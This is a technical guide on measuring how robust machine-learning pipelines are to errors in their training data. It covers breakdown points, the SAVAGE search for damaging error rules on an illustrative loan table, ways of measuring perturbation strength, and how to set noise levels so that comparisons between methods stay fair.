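Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model is a standard way to represent damage of unknown form in robust statistics. A share 1 − η of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and the remaining share η comes from any other distribution. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) also describes a stronger version, in which an adversary inspects all the samples, then chooses a share η of them to replace with arbitrary values. At η = 5%, 40 of the 800 loan rows could contain anything.

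Five incomes, in thousands of euros, are enough to show why this matters:

| Incomes | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 28, 35, 40, 45, 52 | 40 | 40 |
| 28, 35, 40, 45, 5200 | 1,069.6 | 40 |
| 35, 40, 45, 52, 5200 | 1,074.4 | 45 |
| 28, 35, 5200, 5200, 5200 | 3,132.6 | 5,200 |

In the second row, a clerk has typed two extra zeros in the highest income. The mean becomes useless, but the median does not change. In the third row, the bad value replaces the lowest income, and the median moves only to the next higher income. An adversary needs three bad values out of five to control the median.

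The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives a breakdown point of 1/2 for the median and 1/(N + 1) for the mean, since adding one bad value to N good ones is enough to push the mean arbitrarily far. For the mean of 800 incomes, the breakdown point is about 0.12%.

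An estimator that ignores the data and always returns "€40,000" has a breakdown point of 1. Similarly, no error in the training data can harm a classifier that always predicts "repaid". Robustness is therefore hard to interpret without the score on clean data. The definition of the breakdown point also needs adapting for classifiers, because accuracy and AUC are bounded. A tester could define it as the smallest share of damaged rows that lowers a model's score to the majority-class baseline.

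Methods that resist the worst case are usually less precise on clean data. On normally distributed data without errors, the median needs about 57% more values than the mean to be equally precise. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considered it "just as foolish" to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to use uncritically a procedure with one below 5%. A bank that expects errors in 2% of its records has little reason to choose its learning method by how well it performs when 40% of records contain errors.

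The worst case can still matter at very low error rates. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, cite a microcredit trial with more than 16,500 households. Removing 15 of them reverses the estimated effect and makes the opposite result statistically significant. Huang and colleagues calculate that finding such a group by brute force, trying every set of 16 households at one second per analysis, would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

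### How SAVAGE narrows the search

Zhu and colleagues' software, SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors), makes the problem smaller by searching for a rule, such as "delete the incomes of older applicants who repaid", instead of a list of rows. A person can read the rule and decide whether such an error could happen.

Each rule is based on a dependency graph, a diagram with arrows from the columns that influence an error to the column that receives it. An arrow from employment status to recorded income means that the chance of a missing or wrong income depends on employment status, not that employment status affects income itself. The graph also contains a random noise variable, so two applicants with the same features do not always receive the same errors. For selection bias, the arrows point to a yes-or-no indicator of whether the row enters the dataset.

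The graph specifies the columns, and a condition selects the rows. The condition is a set of ranges joined by "and", such as age of at least 45 and income of at least €50,000. A probability determines how many of the selected rows are damaged.

SAVAGE searches in two nested loops. The outer loop is a beam search over graphs. It starts with short conditions, keeps the few most harmful and extends each by one column. The inner loop uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the ranges and the probability for each graph. It begins with a few random settings, divides them into a more harmful and a less harmful group, and fits a probability density to each group. It then tries the setting with the highest ratio of the more harmful group's density to the less harmful group's.

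For each setting, SAVAGE damages the clean training data, runs the whole pipeline and records the score. It doesn't need gradients or other access to the model's internals, so the pipeline can include filling in missing values, removing outliers and decision trees.

### One rule on the loan table

The scores and counts in this example are invented, but the steps follow Zhu and colleagues' procedure.

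1. The tester chooses the error type (missing values), the column (income) and a budget of 10% of the rows, or 80 applicants. The pipeline fills gaps with the mean and trains a logistic regression, which has an AUC of 0.80 on clean data.
2. To save time, Zhu and colleagues require every condition to include the damaged column and the label. The first graph therefore has arrows from true income and repayment to recorded income.
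3. The inner loop tries "income of at least €60,000 and repaid" with a deletion probability of 50%. The condition matches 100 applicants, about 50 incomes disappear, and the AUC falls to 0.78. After 30 trials the best setting is an income of at least €55,000 with a probability of 60%. It matches 130 applicants, deletes about 78 incomes and gives an AUC of 0.75.
4. The outer loop adds each of the other nine features in turn, with 30 new trials for each. Age does the most harm. The rule "income of at least €50,000, aged 45 or over, and repaid" matches 84 applicants and deletes their incomes with a probability of 95%. The AUC is now 0.71. Employment status comes second at 0.73, and a beam of width two keeps both.
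5. Extending these two conditions by one more column gives 15 different combinations. None brings the AUC below 0.71, so the search stops and returns the age rule.

Suppose that 16 of the 100 older high earners defaulted. After the damage, only about 20 of the 100 still have a recorded income, and 16 of those are defaulters. In the recorded data, a high income at that age now looks like a warning sign, and filling in the 80 or so missing incomes with the mean does not correct this.

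The search tested 25 graphs with 30 settings each, or 750 training runs. A random schedule with eleven levels and five seeds needs 55.

### What the search found

Zhu and colleagues first attacked pipelines that clean the data and then train a logistic regression, using missing values in a single column. They used four datasets: Adult (45,000 rows), an employee table (4,700), credit-card defaults (30,000) and police stops (48,000). Gaps in fewer than 10% of rows lowered the AUC by more than 0.05 for most cleaning methods. With gaps in 30% of rows, most losses exceeded 0.15. The police data was an exception, probably because it has few highly predictive features to corrupt.

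These losses may be slightly overstated for some methods. The reference line in the charts is the best clean score that *any* method achieved, so a method whose own clean score was below the line would appear to have lost more than it did.

On Adult, as on the employee table, label errors and selection bias did more harm than missing values. With either one in 15% of rows, AUC fell below 0.6 under every cleaning method, lower than with 30% missing values. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to larger changes in the relationship between features and label.

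Methods designed for dirty data gave limited protection. Fair Sampler, which is meant to keep a model fair when labels are wrong, was tested on the Adult dataset with label errors in up to 10% of rows, chosen to make the model unfair. The gap in true positive rates between groups was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary logistic regression trained on the same damaged data. But Fair Sampler's F1 score was only 0.20, so few people would want to use the resulting classifier. The ordinary model scored 0.32, and every fairness method in the comparison had scored at least 0.471 on clean data.

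The errors found by the search also damaged conformal prediction, which gives a range instead of a single number and guarantees how often the range contains the true value. Zhu and colleagues used a table of 442 diabetes patients and allowed missing values in up to 30% of the training rows. CP-MDA-Nested is a version of conformal prediction designed for missing values.

| Method | Target coverage | Clean training data | Damaged training data |
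|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 95% | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| CP-MDA-Nested | 95% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Split conformal prediction | 80% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| CP-MDA-Nested | 80% | 81.6% | 73.5% |

These results are consistent with the guarantee for CP-MDA-Nested, which assumes that gaps do not depend on the label once the features are known, because SAVAGE searches for gaps that do. They are still a practical warning, since a user who sees only the damaged table may have no way to check the assumption. The size of the drop is less certain, because coverage at the 80% target already varied between runs on clean data, with a standard deviation of about five points.

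Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with Shades-of-Null, a benchmark with hand-written patterns of missing values. The patterns SAVAGE found did considerably more harm at the same budget. The main difference was that SAVAGE's patterns could depend on the label, while the hand-written ones did not. Some of the advantage therefore comes from allowing a harsher kind of pattern, which a tester could also write by hand. SAVAGE also did more harm than several data-poisoning methods, but that comparison favored SAVAGE because poisoning methods often rely on gradients and ignore the cleaning steps in a pipeline.

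### How far to trust the worst case

A very harmful rule may be rare. For the employee data and one cleaning method, Zhu and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings for each of the 5,619 possible graphs. The AUC fell by less than 0.08 for 4,885 graphs and by 0.24 or more for only 16. In all 16, errors depended on both the label and the damaged column. Random sampling misses the worst rules because so few graphs produce them. An organisation would be unlikely to have one of these rules if every graph were equally likely, but the causes of real errors are not random, so the 16 graphs are not necessarily rare in practice.

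Zhu and colleagues reply that "adversarial" does not have to mean extreme. The user can cap the share of damaged rows, limit the ranges and probabilities, exclude combinations that validation checks would catch, and rerun the search without any rule that looks unrealistic. How well this works depends on how well the user knows the data. A bank could produce almost exactly the pattern in the loan table's age rule by deleting income documents soon after a loan is repaid and keeping defaulters' files for legal reasons. Yet the rule looks absurd at first, because nobody knows at the time of application who will repay. A tester should look for such a process before dismissing a rule or presenting it as a serious risk.

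The search may also exploit a weakness specific to one pipeline, though Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that the errors it finds transfer to others. They searched for harmful graphs with a gap-filling method that needs fairly little compute, then reused the graphs against two automated cleaning systems, BoostClean and H2O, retuning only the ranges and probabilities. The AUCs were within 0.01 of those from a full search on each system. Rules found on 1% of a mortgage table with 3.2 million rows remained harmful on the full table, and the search took under 20 minutes instead of an estimated 17.8 hours.

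Transferred attacks can make a method look more robust than it is. Diffprep, a cleaning method that adapts to the model, held up best on the credit-card data, but Zhu and colleagues attacked it with graphs found for the less compute-intensive method. A full search against Diffprep might have found a graph that it handles badly.

A search that finds nothing harmful is only weak evidence of robustness, because it covers only the rules it tried, whereas the theorem about the median covers every possible bad value. SAVAGE damages one column at a time in these experiments, and its beam search can discard a column that would have been harmful only in combination with two others. Huang and colleagues show that, even for ordinary linear regression with one feature, several published shortcuts failed to find small groups of rows whose removal would reverse a result, sometimes because one outlier hid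 the influence of another. Only a greedy method, which removes the most influential row, refits the model and repeats, passed all their tests, and it could still fail on other data.

### A held-out check

SAVAGE uses the same test set to score every candidate and to report the final result. The lowest of 750 scores is therefore likely to be too low, partly because the rule that produced it may do more damage on those test rows than it would on others. A fall from 0.85 to 0.58 on a dataset as large as Adult is too large to be due to chance. But the loan example has only 200 test applicants, 60 of whom defaulted, which gives an AUC a standard error of nearly 0.04, so much of a small loss could be due to chance.

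The remedy is to keep the test set out of the search:

1. Split the 800 training applicants into 600 for training and 200 for scoring candidates. The budget of 10% is now 60 rows.
2. Run the whole search on these two parts and fix the winning rule, including its ranges and probability.
3. Apply the rule to the 600 clean training rows with several new random seeds, train a model each time and score it on the 200 untouched test applicants.
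4. Do the same with an equal number of incomes deleted at random. The difference between the two average scores is the harm that comes from the rule's structure.

If the search measured a loss of 0.09 but the held-out test measures 0.05, the tester should report 0.05. Running the fixed rule through a second pipeline shows whether the weakness is specific to the first.

To compare several learning methods, the tester can run a search of the same size against each one, then apply every winning rule to every method. Each method's lowest held-out score serves as its worst case. Testing all the methods with a rule tuned against only one would put that method at a disadvantage.

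### Random levels, structured levels or a search

| Test | When to use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors at several levels | For a first comparison, or when errors really are haphazard, such as occasional typing mistakes | Says little about systematic errors |
| Structured errors at several levels | When the tester knows or suspects a cause, such as one branch that often omits incomes | Covers only the causes someone thought of |
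| Search for the worst rule | When failure would be costly and the causes of errors are unknown | Takes many training runs and gives no estimate of how likely the rule is |

For most comparisons, random levels and a few structured ones are enough. The subgroup errors in *Fault Lines* changed the ranking of models without any search. A search is more useful for the one or two methods that remain, shortly before the bank puts a model into use. If the search finds a plausible rule, the tester can turn it into an ordinary schedule by raising the deletion probability in steps from zero. This shows how much of the error the model can tolerate before the loss becomes serious.

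## Measuring how strong a perturbation is

A setting of "30% missing" on the loan table can delete 2,400 values or 36, depending on what the percentage refers to. The training set has 800 rows and ten features, which makes 8,000 feature values:

| "30% missing" refers to | Values deleted | Share of all feature values |
|---|---|---|
| All feature values | 2,400 | 30% |
| Rows, each losing five features | 1,200 | 15% |
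| Rows, each losing one feature | 240 | 3% |
| The income column | 240 | 3% |
| The incomes of the 120 self-employed | 36 | 0.45% |

Converting between the share of missing values and the share of incomplete rows requires knowing where the gaps fall. If each of the ten features loses 10% of its values independently, only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the rows stay complete, so a tester who counts values could call the dataset 10% damaged, while one who counts rows could call it 65% damaged. With *m* columns and independent gaps at rate *p*, the share of rows with at least one gap is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. To keep that share at 10% in the loan table, a tester could delete only about 1% of each column.

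### Which unit a setting uses

For missing values and wrong categories, Budach and colleagues set the share of values to damage in each feature. If a feature already has missing values, their procedure adds only enough new ones to reach that share, so the share includes the values that were already missing. For numeric features, they set the width of the noise. For duplicates, they set the size of the new dataset divided by the size of the old one.

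Zhu and colleagues count the share of rows with at least one error. The R function `ampute` also counts rows by default, but setting `bycases = FALSE`, an option described in R Documentation's *Generate missing data for simulation purposes*, makes it count cells. Its default proportion is 50%.

| Setting of 10% missing values | Values deleted from the loan table | Rows affected |
|---|---|---|
| Budach and colleagues, all ten features | 800 | about 520 |
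| SAVAGE, one column | up to 80 | up to 80 |
| ampute, default | about 80 | about 80 |
| ampute, counting cells, one gap per row | about 800 | all 800 |

### Comparing the damaged table with the clean one

Whatever the unit, the tester can measure the realised strength by comparing the two tables. The appropriate measure depends on the error type:

| Damage | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels or categories | Mismatch rate | Changed values / all values |
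| Missing values | Completeness | 1 − missing values / (rows × features) |
| Altered numbers | Average distance | Mean of \|recorded − true\|, divided by the clean standard deviation |
| Altered numbers | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance of the clean feature / variance of the errors |
| Duplicate rows | Uniqueness | (distinct rows − 1) / (all rows − 1) |
| Removed rows | Removal rate | Rows removed / original rows, overall and by class |

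Altered numbers need more than one measure. The two income tests from the section on feature errors, one with large errors in 80 incomes and the other with small errors in all 800, have the same average distance but differ on everything else:

| | ±€20,000 in 10% of rows | ±€2,000 in every row |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | 10% | 100% |
| Average distance | €2,000 (0.1 s.d.) | €2,000 (0.1 s.d.) |
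| Signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | 100 |

Budach and colleagues measure inconsistent spelling as the smallest number of replacements that would make the column consistent, divided by the number of rows. This can differ considerably from the share of entries changed. If the tester changes 80% of the entries to a single new spelling, replacing the other 20% makes the column consistent, so the inconsistency is 0.2. If the tester divides the same 80% equally among four new spellings, each of the five spellings covers a fifth of the column, and the inconsistency is 0.8.

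Uniqueness doesn't measure how evenly copies are spread across rows. Copying every one of the 800 rows once and copying a single row 800 times both produce 1,600 rows and a uniqueness of 0.5, but in the second dataset one applicant makes up half the data. The effective sample size from survey statistics distinguishes the two. It equals (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the number of times each distinct row appears. This gives 800 for the first dataset and about 4 for the second.

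### Dividing by a mean near zero

Budach and colleagues measure the accuracy of a numeric feature as

accuracy = 1 − average distance / mean of the true values.

This works for incomes, but many features have a mean close to zero. Take the monthly change in an applicant's bank balance, and add noise with a standard deviation of €50. The average distance is about €40 (for normally distributed noise it is always 0.8 times the standard deviation). The accuracy then depends almost entirely on the mean:

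| Mean monthly change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| €400 | 0.90 |
| €10 | −3.0 |
| €0 | Undefined |
| −€10 | 5.0 |

The noise is equally harmful in all four rows. When the mean is negative, the damaged column scores above 1, the accuracy of a perfect column.

Budach and colleagues note that the measure can fall below zero, but all the reasonably damaged datasets they tested scored above it. For features with a positive mean, this follows almost automatically from how they generate noise. The measure divides by the mean, and the width of the noise is proportional to the mean, so the mean cancels out and accuracy can't fall much below 0.2 at any noise level up to 1. Errors from another source may not scale with the mean, so they could push the measure below zero. Dividing the average distance by the clean standard deviation instead avoids the problem of a mean near zero, since the standard deviation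 is zero only for a column that never varies.

### How much of the label signal survives

The mismatch rate tells the tester how many labels are wrong, but 40% wrong labels do far more damage with two classes than with ten. Suppose symmetric noise changes a share *d* of the labels, and let η_*j* be the true probability that a sample with given features belongs to class *j*. A sample can end up with label *j* in two ways: it belongs to *j* and keeps its label, or it belongs to another class and moves to *j*. Therefore

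P(recorded label is *j*) = (1 − *d*)η_*j* + [*d*/(*K* − 1)](1 − η_*j*)

= *d*/(*K* − 1) + [1 − *dK*/(*K* − 1)]η_*j*.

The first term is the same for every class, so it says nothing about which class is more likely. The differences between classes are in the second term, and the noise multiplies them all by

signal factor = 1 − *dK*/(*K* − 1).

At 40% noise, the factor is 0.20 for two classes and about 0.56 for ten. It reaches zero at 50% noise for two classes and at 90% for ten.

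*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* suggests interpreting the signal factor as the share of labels left alone when the tester redraws the rest from all *K* classes. If the tester redraws a share *p* of the labels, the factor is 1 − *p*.

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives the same factor for comparisons between classifiers. For a family of loss functions that includes the error rate, symmetric noise multiplies the difference in expected loss between any two classifiers by the signal factor. If one classifier is truly 10 points more accurate than another, it will appear 2 points better on labels with 40% noise when there are two classes, and 5.6 points better when there are ten. This matters when a method uses noisy validation data to choose its settings, because detecting a difference one fifth as large with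 the same confidence takes roughly 25 times as many samples.

Another way to measure the loss is in bits. With two equally common classes, a clean label carries one bit of information about the true class, and a noisy one carries

1 + *d* log₂ *d* + (1 − *d*) log₂(1 − *d*).

| Wrong labels | Signal factor, 2 classes | Signal factor, 10 classes | Bits per label, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
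| 10% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Flipping the first 10% of labels removes almost half the information, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Deleting 10% of the labels, with the gaps visible, would leave an average of 0.90 bits per label. By this measure, flipping 10% of labels is as damaging as deleting 47%.

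These figures describe the data and do not predict a model's score. In earlier experiments, a boosted-tree method lost only about one point of accuracy when 30 to 40% of labels were flipped at random. A large dataset contains far more information than a model needs, so even the 0.03 bits per label left at 40% noise may be enough with a million labels. With 800 labels, the total at that noise level is only about 23 bits.

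### Unequal flip rates and errors already in the data

When the two classes have different flip rates, the signal factor is 1 minus the sum of the rates. In the earlier example of class-conditional noise, the bank mislabelled 2% of repaid loans and 15% of defaults, so the factor is 0.83. Symmetric noise at 8.5% has the same factor but leaves the dividing line at a true default risk of 50%, whereas the bank's errors move it to 58%. The tester should therefore report the whole table of true and recorded labels alongside the factor.

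For larger transition matrices, *contraction coefficients* play a similar role. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) uses them to measure how much a noise process corrupts data. A coefficient of 0.2 means that at most 20% of the information in the clean data survives, by the chosen measure of information. For symmetric label noise, the signal factor is the contraction coefficient based on total variation distance.

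Signal factors multiply, which helps account for errors already in the labels. If 5% of the bank's labels were already wrong and the tester flips 20% at random, the combined factor is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so 23% of the labels are now wrong, though the tester can observe only the 20% that were flipped.

*Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) tested whether such earlier damage changes the point at which classifiers break down. The experiments randomly changed DNA letters in the training data, and the classifiers broke down when the probability of a change reached 0.75. That point stayed the same when the starting data had already been degraded at a probability of 0.5 or 0.9. The paper concludes that breakdown depends on damage relative to the starting data, because classifiers treat that data as true.

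There may be a simpler explanation. DNA has four letters, and if each change picks one of the other three at random, the signal factor for *K* = 4 is zero at 0.75. No signal would survive at that level, whatever the quality of the starting data. Scores at milder levels would be a better test of whether earlier damage matters.

### Noise in a numeric feature

For numeric features, the shrinking regression slope from the earlier example gives a comparable measure. That example used a feature with a variance of 1. More generally, let the target be *y* = β*x* + *e*, where *e* is unpredictable variation, and let the clean feature *x* have a standard deviation of *s*. If the tester adds independent noise *u* with a standard deviation of *r* times *s*, the model sees only *w* = *x* + *u*, and with enough data the least-squares slope is

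slope = Cov(*w*, *y*) / Var(*w*) = β*s*² / (*s*² + *r*²*s*²) = β / (1 + *r*²).

The noise leaves the covariance alone, because it has nothing to do with *y*, but increases the variance in the denominator. Suppose each additional €10,000 of income reduces the expected loss on a loan by €1,000, and incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000:

| Noise, s.d. | *r* | Share of slope kept | Estimated reduction per €10,000 |
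|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 | €990 |
| €10,000 | 0.5 | 0.80 | €800 |
| €20,000 | 1 | 0.50 | €500 |

The slope hardly changes at first, unlike label information, which falls fastest at the start.

The formula also covers noise in only some rows if *r*² is the average squared error across all rows divided by *s*². The slope falls to 91% of its original value when 10% of incomes are wrong by €20,000, and to 99% when every income is wrong by €2,000. If the tester instead swaps incomes among a random share *q* of applicants, the spread of the column stays the same and the slope falls to about 1 − *q* of its original value. Swapping 9% of incomes therefore reduces the slope about as much as €20,000 errors in 10% of them.

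The calculation is more complicated with several correlated features. If the loan amount rises with income, a model trained on noisy incomes will shift some weight from income to the loan amount, and its predictions may worsen less than the income slope suggests.

### Predicting where the errors are

All these measures describe the amount of damage, but two datasets with the same amount can affect a model very differently. Zhu and colleagues compared hand-written patterns of missing values with patterns found by SAVAGE. The F1 score was 0.95 on clean data. At a budget of 30% of the rows, it fell to 0.87 with a hand-written pattern and to 0.36 with the pattern that SAVAGE found.

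A tester can measure how structured the errors are by training a classifier to predict the error mask, the table that marks which values are damaged. If the classifier does no better than chance, its AUC is about 0.5 and the errors look random. A higher AUC means that the positions of the errors depend on the data, regardless of how many errors there are.

The three rules for deleting incomes in the section on missing values illustrate this. Each of them deletes about 160 of the 800 incomes:

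| Rule | Among missing incomes | Among recorded incomes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR: 20% of all applicants | No pattern | No pattern | 0.50 |
| MAR: 65% of the self-employed, 12% of others | 49% self-employed | 7% self-employed | 0.71 |
| MNAR: 35% above the median income, 5% below | 88% above the median | 41% above the median | 0.73 |

The AUC with a single yes-or-no predictor is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two percentages. In the MAR row, for example, the AUC is 0.5 + (0.49 − 0.07)/2 = 0.71.

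Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *A flexible approach for variable selection in large-scale healthcare database studies*, used this measure on simulated health data with MAR gaps in four features and the outcome. For each of these five variables, they regressed a missingness indicator on the variables that influenced whether its values were missing. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, which they described as strong MAR. There is no agreed threshold for "strong", so the AUC is more informative than the label.

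### MechDetect's three prediction tasks

*MechDetect* uses mask prediction to identify the error mechanism of a column. It trains a boosted-tree classifier on three tasks, shown here for missing incomes:

1. In the Complete task, the classifier predicts which incomes are missing from all columns, including the true incomes.
2. In the Shuffled task, it uses the same columns, but the mask is in random order. Any real connection is gone, so the scores show what chance alone produces.
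3. In the Excluded task, it predicts the real mask without the income column.

Ten-fold cross-validation gives ten AUC scores per task, and a rank test compares the sets of scores. If Complete does not score clearly higher than Shuffled, MechDetect classifies the errors as MCAR. If it does, MechDetect compares Complete with Excluded. If Complete scores clearly higher again, the true incomes add information that the other columns lack, and MechDetect classifies the errors as MNAR. Otherwise, it classifies them as MAR.

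Across 101 datasets and error rates from 10 to 90%, MechDetect identified the mechanism correctly in 89% of cases on average. Its main weakness is correlated columns. If the loan amount closely follows income, the classifier can use large loans to predict which high incomes are missing, so an MNAR mechanism looks like MAR.

The method also needs clean values. In an experiment that used the damaged table as input, the classifier could detect the gaps directly. Complete therefore scored near-perfectly even for random gaps, and the median accuracy for MCAR fell to about zero. A bank investigating its own records may not have the true values, but someone running a perturbation test has both the clean table and the mask.

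Since the tester chose the mechanism, the three AUCs are more useful than the final verdict. They can reveal a programming mistake, such as a supposedly random deletion with an AUC of 0.8. The tester should also include the label among the predictors, because errors that depend on the label are often the most harmful. The MechDetect experiments left the label out because they did not cover the performance of models trained on the data.

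A high AUC does not by itself mean serious harm. For the age rule in the SAVAGE example, the AUC for predicting the gaps is above 0.99 with the label and about 0.99 without it, because age and income already identify nearly all the affected rows. Yet most of the harm comes from the gaps' dependence on repayment. A table of error rates by subgroup and class shows this dependence directly, with a rate of 95% for older high earners who repaid and 0% for those who defaulted.

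### Is there one scale for every error type?

The percentage of corrupted values doesn't show whether 20% wrong labels is a stronger perturbation than 20% missing incomes. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, defines a separate severity function for each error type, but in his experiments severity is always the percentage of corrupted values, from 0 to 80%. Named grades, such as the mild, moderate and severe levels that Islam and colleagues use, don't show which type of error is the stronger perturbation either.

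Theory offers limited help. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) represents any corruption as a rule that randomly turns each true sample into a recorded one, which generalizes a transition matrix to every kind of data. A general theorem then guarantees that the lowest worst-case expected loss any method can achieve is no lower on corrupted data than on clean data. But the theorem does not rank one corruption against another. Any ranking for a particular dataset also depends on the task, since even severe noise in incomes is harmless for predicting repayment if income has no bearing on it.

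One practical measure of a perturbation's strength is the distance between the clean and damaged distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to each feature separately to penalize cleaning steps that distort the data, and tests the resulting method on missing values, outliers and duplicates.

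A column-by-column distance can greatly understate the strength of a perturbation. Swapping incomes between applicants gives a distance of zero, even if every applicant ends up with the wrong income. Flipping labels equally often in two balanced classes also gives about zero. For normally distributed incomes with noise at *r* = 0.5, the Wasserstein distance is about €1,900, although incomes are wrong by about €8,000 on average. Comparing whole rows would detect swaps and flips, but the tester would then have to decide how many euros of income error equal one wrong label.

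### Calibrating with a reference model

The other approach is to let a model set the scale. The tester trains a reference model on each damaged dataset and treats two perturbations as equally strong if they reduce its score by the same amount. The best-known version is for test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C with 15 types of corruption at five levels each. They add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

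corruption error = Σ error of the tested model / Σ error of AlexNet.

Hendrycks and Dietterich then average the 15 results. Without the division, corruptions that are hard for every model would dominate the average. They write that "any baseline will do" for this adjustment.

The choice does affect which corruptions count as severe. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's raw error rates. Multiplying them by the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for ResNet-50, a newer network, gives ResNet-50's approximate error rates:

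| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error |
|---|---|---|
| Changed contrast | 85% | 61% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 83% | 74% |
| Fog | 82% | 54% |
| Elastic distortion | 65% | 55% |

Contrast changes are slightly more severe than glass blur for AlexNet but much less severe for ResNet-50. Fog is 17 points worse than elastic distortion for AlexNet, but the two are about equal for ResNet-50.

The choice of reference model can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A has an error rate of 50% on fog and 60% on elastic distortion, while model B has 60% and 51%. With AlexNet as the reference, B has the lower average corruption error, 0.76 against 0.77. With ResNet-50, A has the lower average, 1.01 against 1.02. The reference cancels out only when the models are compared on a single corruption.

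Changing the reference also prevents direct comparison with earlier work. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) dropped the AlexNet adjustment because the models it tested had very different architectures, and it used only two of the five severity levels. The paper states that its scores are not directly comparable with published ones.

The same problem arises with training data, and it can be larger. Suppose a clerk adds an extra zero to 5% of the incomes in the loan table. If the incomes have a mean of €40,000 and a standard deviation of €20,000, the least-squares slope falls to about 7% of its true value, whereas Gaussian noise with *r* = 1 reduces it to 50%. The extra zeros therefore do far more damage to a linear regression. The noise would probably do more damage to a decision tree, because it makes every income wrong, by €16,000 on average. The extra zeros leave 95% of the incomes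 correct, and since a tree splits incomes at thresholds, an income of €420,000 has no more influence than one of €100,000.

Calibrating with a reference model is still useful for choosing roughly comparable levels, provided the reference is not one of the methods under comparison. Using two very different references, such as a linear model and a tree, shows how much the levels depend on the choice of reference. The tester should also report the direct measures, because readers cannot work out "12% of labels flipped" from "a loss of five AUC points".

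### What to report

For each damaged dataset, readers need:

- the unit of the nominal level (cells, rows, one column or one subgroup) and the columns involved
- the realised strength, counted from the error mask, with its range over the random seeds
- any errors or gaps known to exist in the clean dataset, and whether the level includes them
- for labels, the number of samples for each combination of true and recorded class
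- for numeric features, the share of values changed, the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the clean feature, and the number of values cut off at a limit
- for missing values, both the share of cells deleted and the share of rows left complete
- for duplicated or removed rows, the final number of rows, the number of distinct rows and the class proportions
- the error rate in each class and in the main subgroups
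- the AUC for predicting the error mask, with and without the damaged column, and whether the predictors included the label
- the reference model and its raw scores, if the tester used one to set the levels.

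## Setting the levels and keeping the comparison fair

The quickest way to test robustness is to perturb the training data once, at one plausible level, and compare the scores. A perturbation schedule takes several times as many training runs, so it is only worth using if it reveals something a single level cannot.

### Why a single level can mislead

The best method at one level may not be the best at another. Jackson and colleagues flipped training labels at random and reported these average AUCs for CatBoost, the boosted-tree model, and FT Transformer, a neural network for tables:

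| | No added noise | 10–20% of labels flipped | 30–40% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 83.95 | 81.92 | 78.77 |
| FT Transformer | 82.44 | 81.08 | 80.98 |

CatBoost leads by 0.8 points in the middle column and the transformer leads by 2.2 points in the last, so a tester who looked at only one of these columns would choose a method based on which column it was.

The crossing is only suggestive, because CatBoost's average covers 15 datasets and the transformer's covers 13. The two datasets missing from the transformer's average have very many features, and CatBoost tended to lose the most accuracy on datasets with many features. If CatBoost's AUC on those two averaged about 64 at the highest noise levels, its average on the other 13 would be about 81, the same as the transformer's.

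Testing at a single mild level can also miss the point beyond which performance falls quickly. When Budach and colleagues added noise to the training features of a survey on contraceptive use, the classifiers held up until feature quality had fallen to 0.8, then declined faster and ended below the majority-class baseline. On the telephone-customer data, logistic regression and the support vector machine seemed very robust up to a certain point, then dropped rapidly to the baseline.

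An undocumented choice of level can favour one method, even unintentionally. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024) reports that Co-Teaching+, a variant of Co-Teaching, scored 2.6 points below plain training when 15% of labels were wrong at random, but seemed to do better at higher levels. A developer who tried several levels and published only the one that suited them could make the method look useful or harmful. Fixing the whole schedule of levels in advance prevents this.

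Finally, other people can't reproduce an ad hoc corruption or pool its results with their own. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, warn that a tiny change in how noise is generated can produce contradictory findings. For example, *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for tables, replaced up to 50% of the training labels in two-class datasets with random ones, so probably at most 25% of all labels were wrong. Jackson and colleagues also went up to 50% but flipped every selected label. Plotting both sets of results against "50% noise" would compare data that keeps half its label signal with data that keeps none.

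### Realism as a second axis

An even grid of random flips is systematic, but critics can fairly object that real errors look nothing like it. The AlleNoise dataset supports them. It contains 502,310 product titles from the online marketplace Allegro in 5,692 categories, and 15% of the products were listed in the wrong category. Customer complaints and Allegro's own staff supplied the right one. Because both labels are known, Rączkowska and colleagues could also add artificial errors to the corrected labels at the same 15% rate. They compared plain training with several methods for noisy labels, including early-learning regularisation (ELR):

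| Errors in 15% of labels | Accuracy, plain training | Accuracy, ELR |
|---|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | 74.85% | 74.81% |
| Symmetric | 71.97% | 72.15% |
| Between closely related categories | 71.77% | 73.07% |
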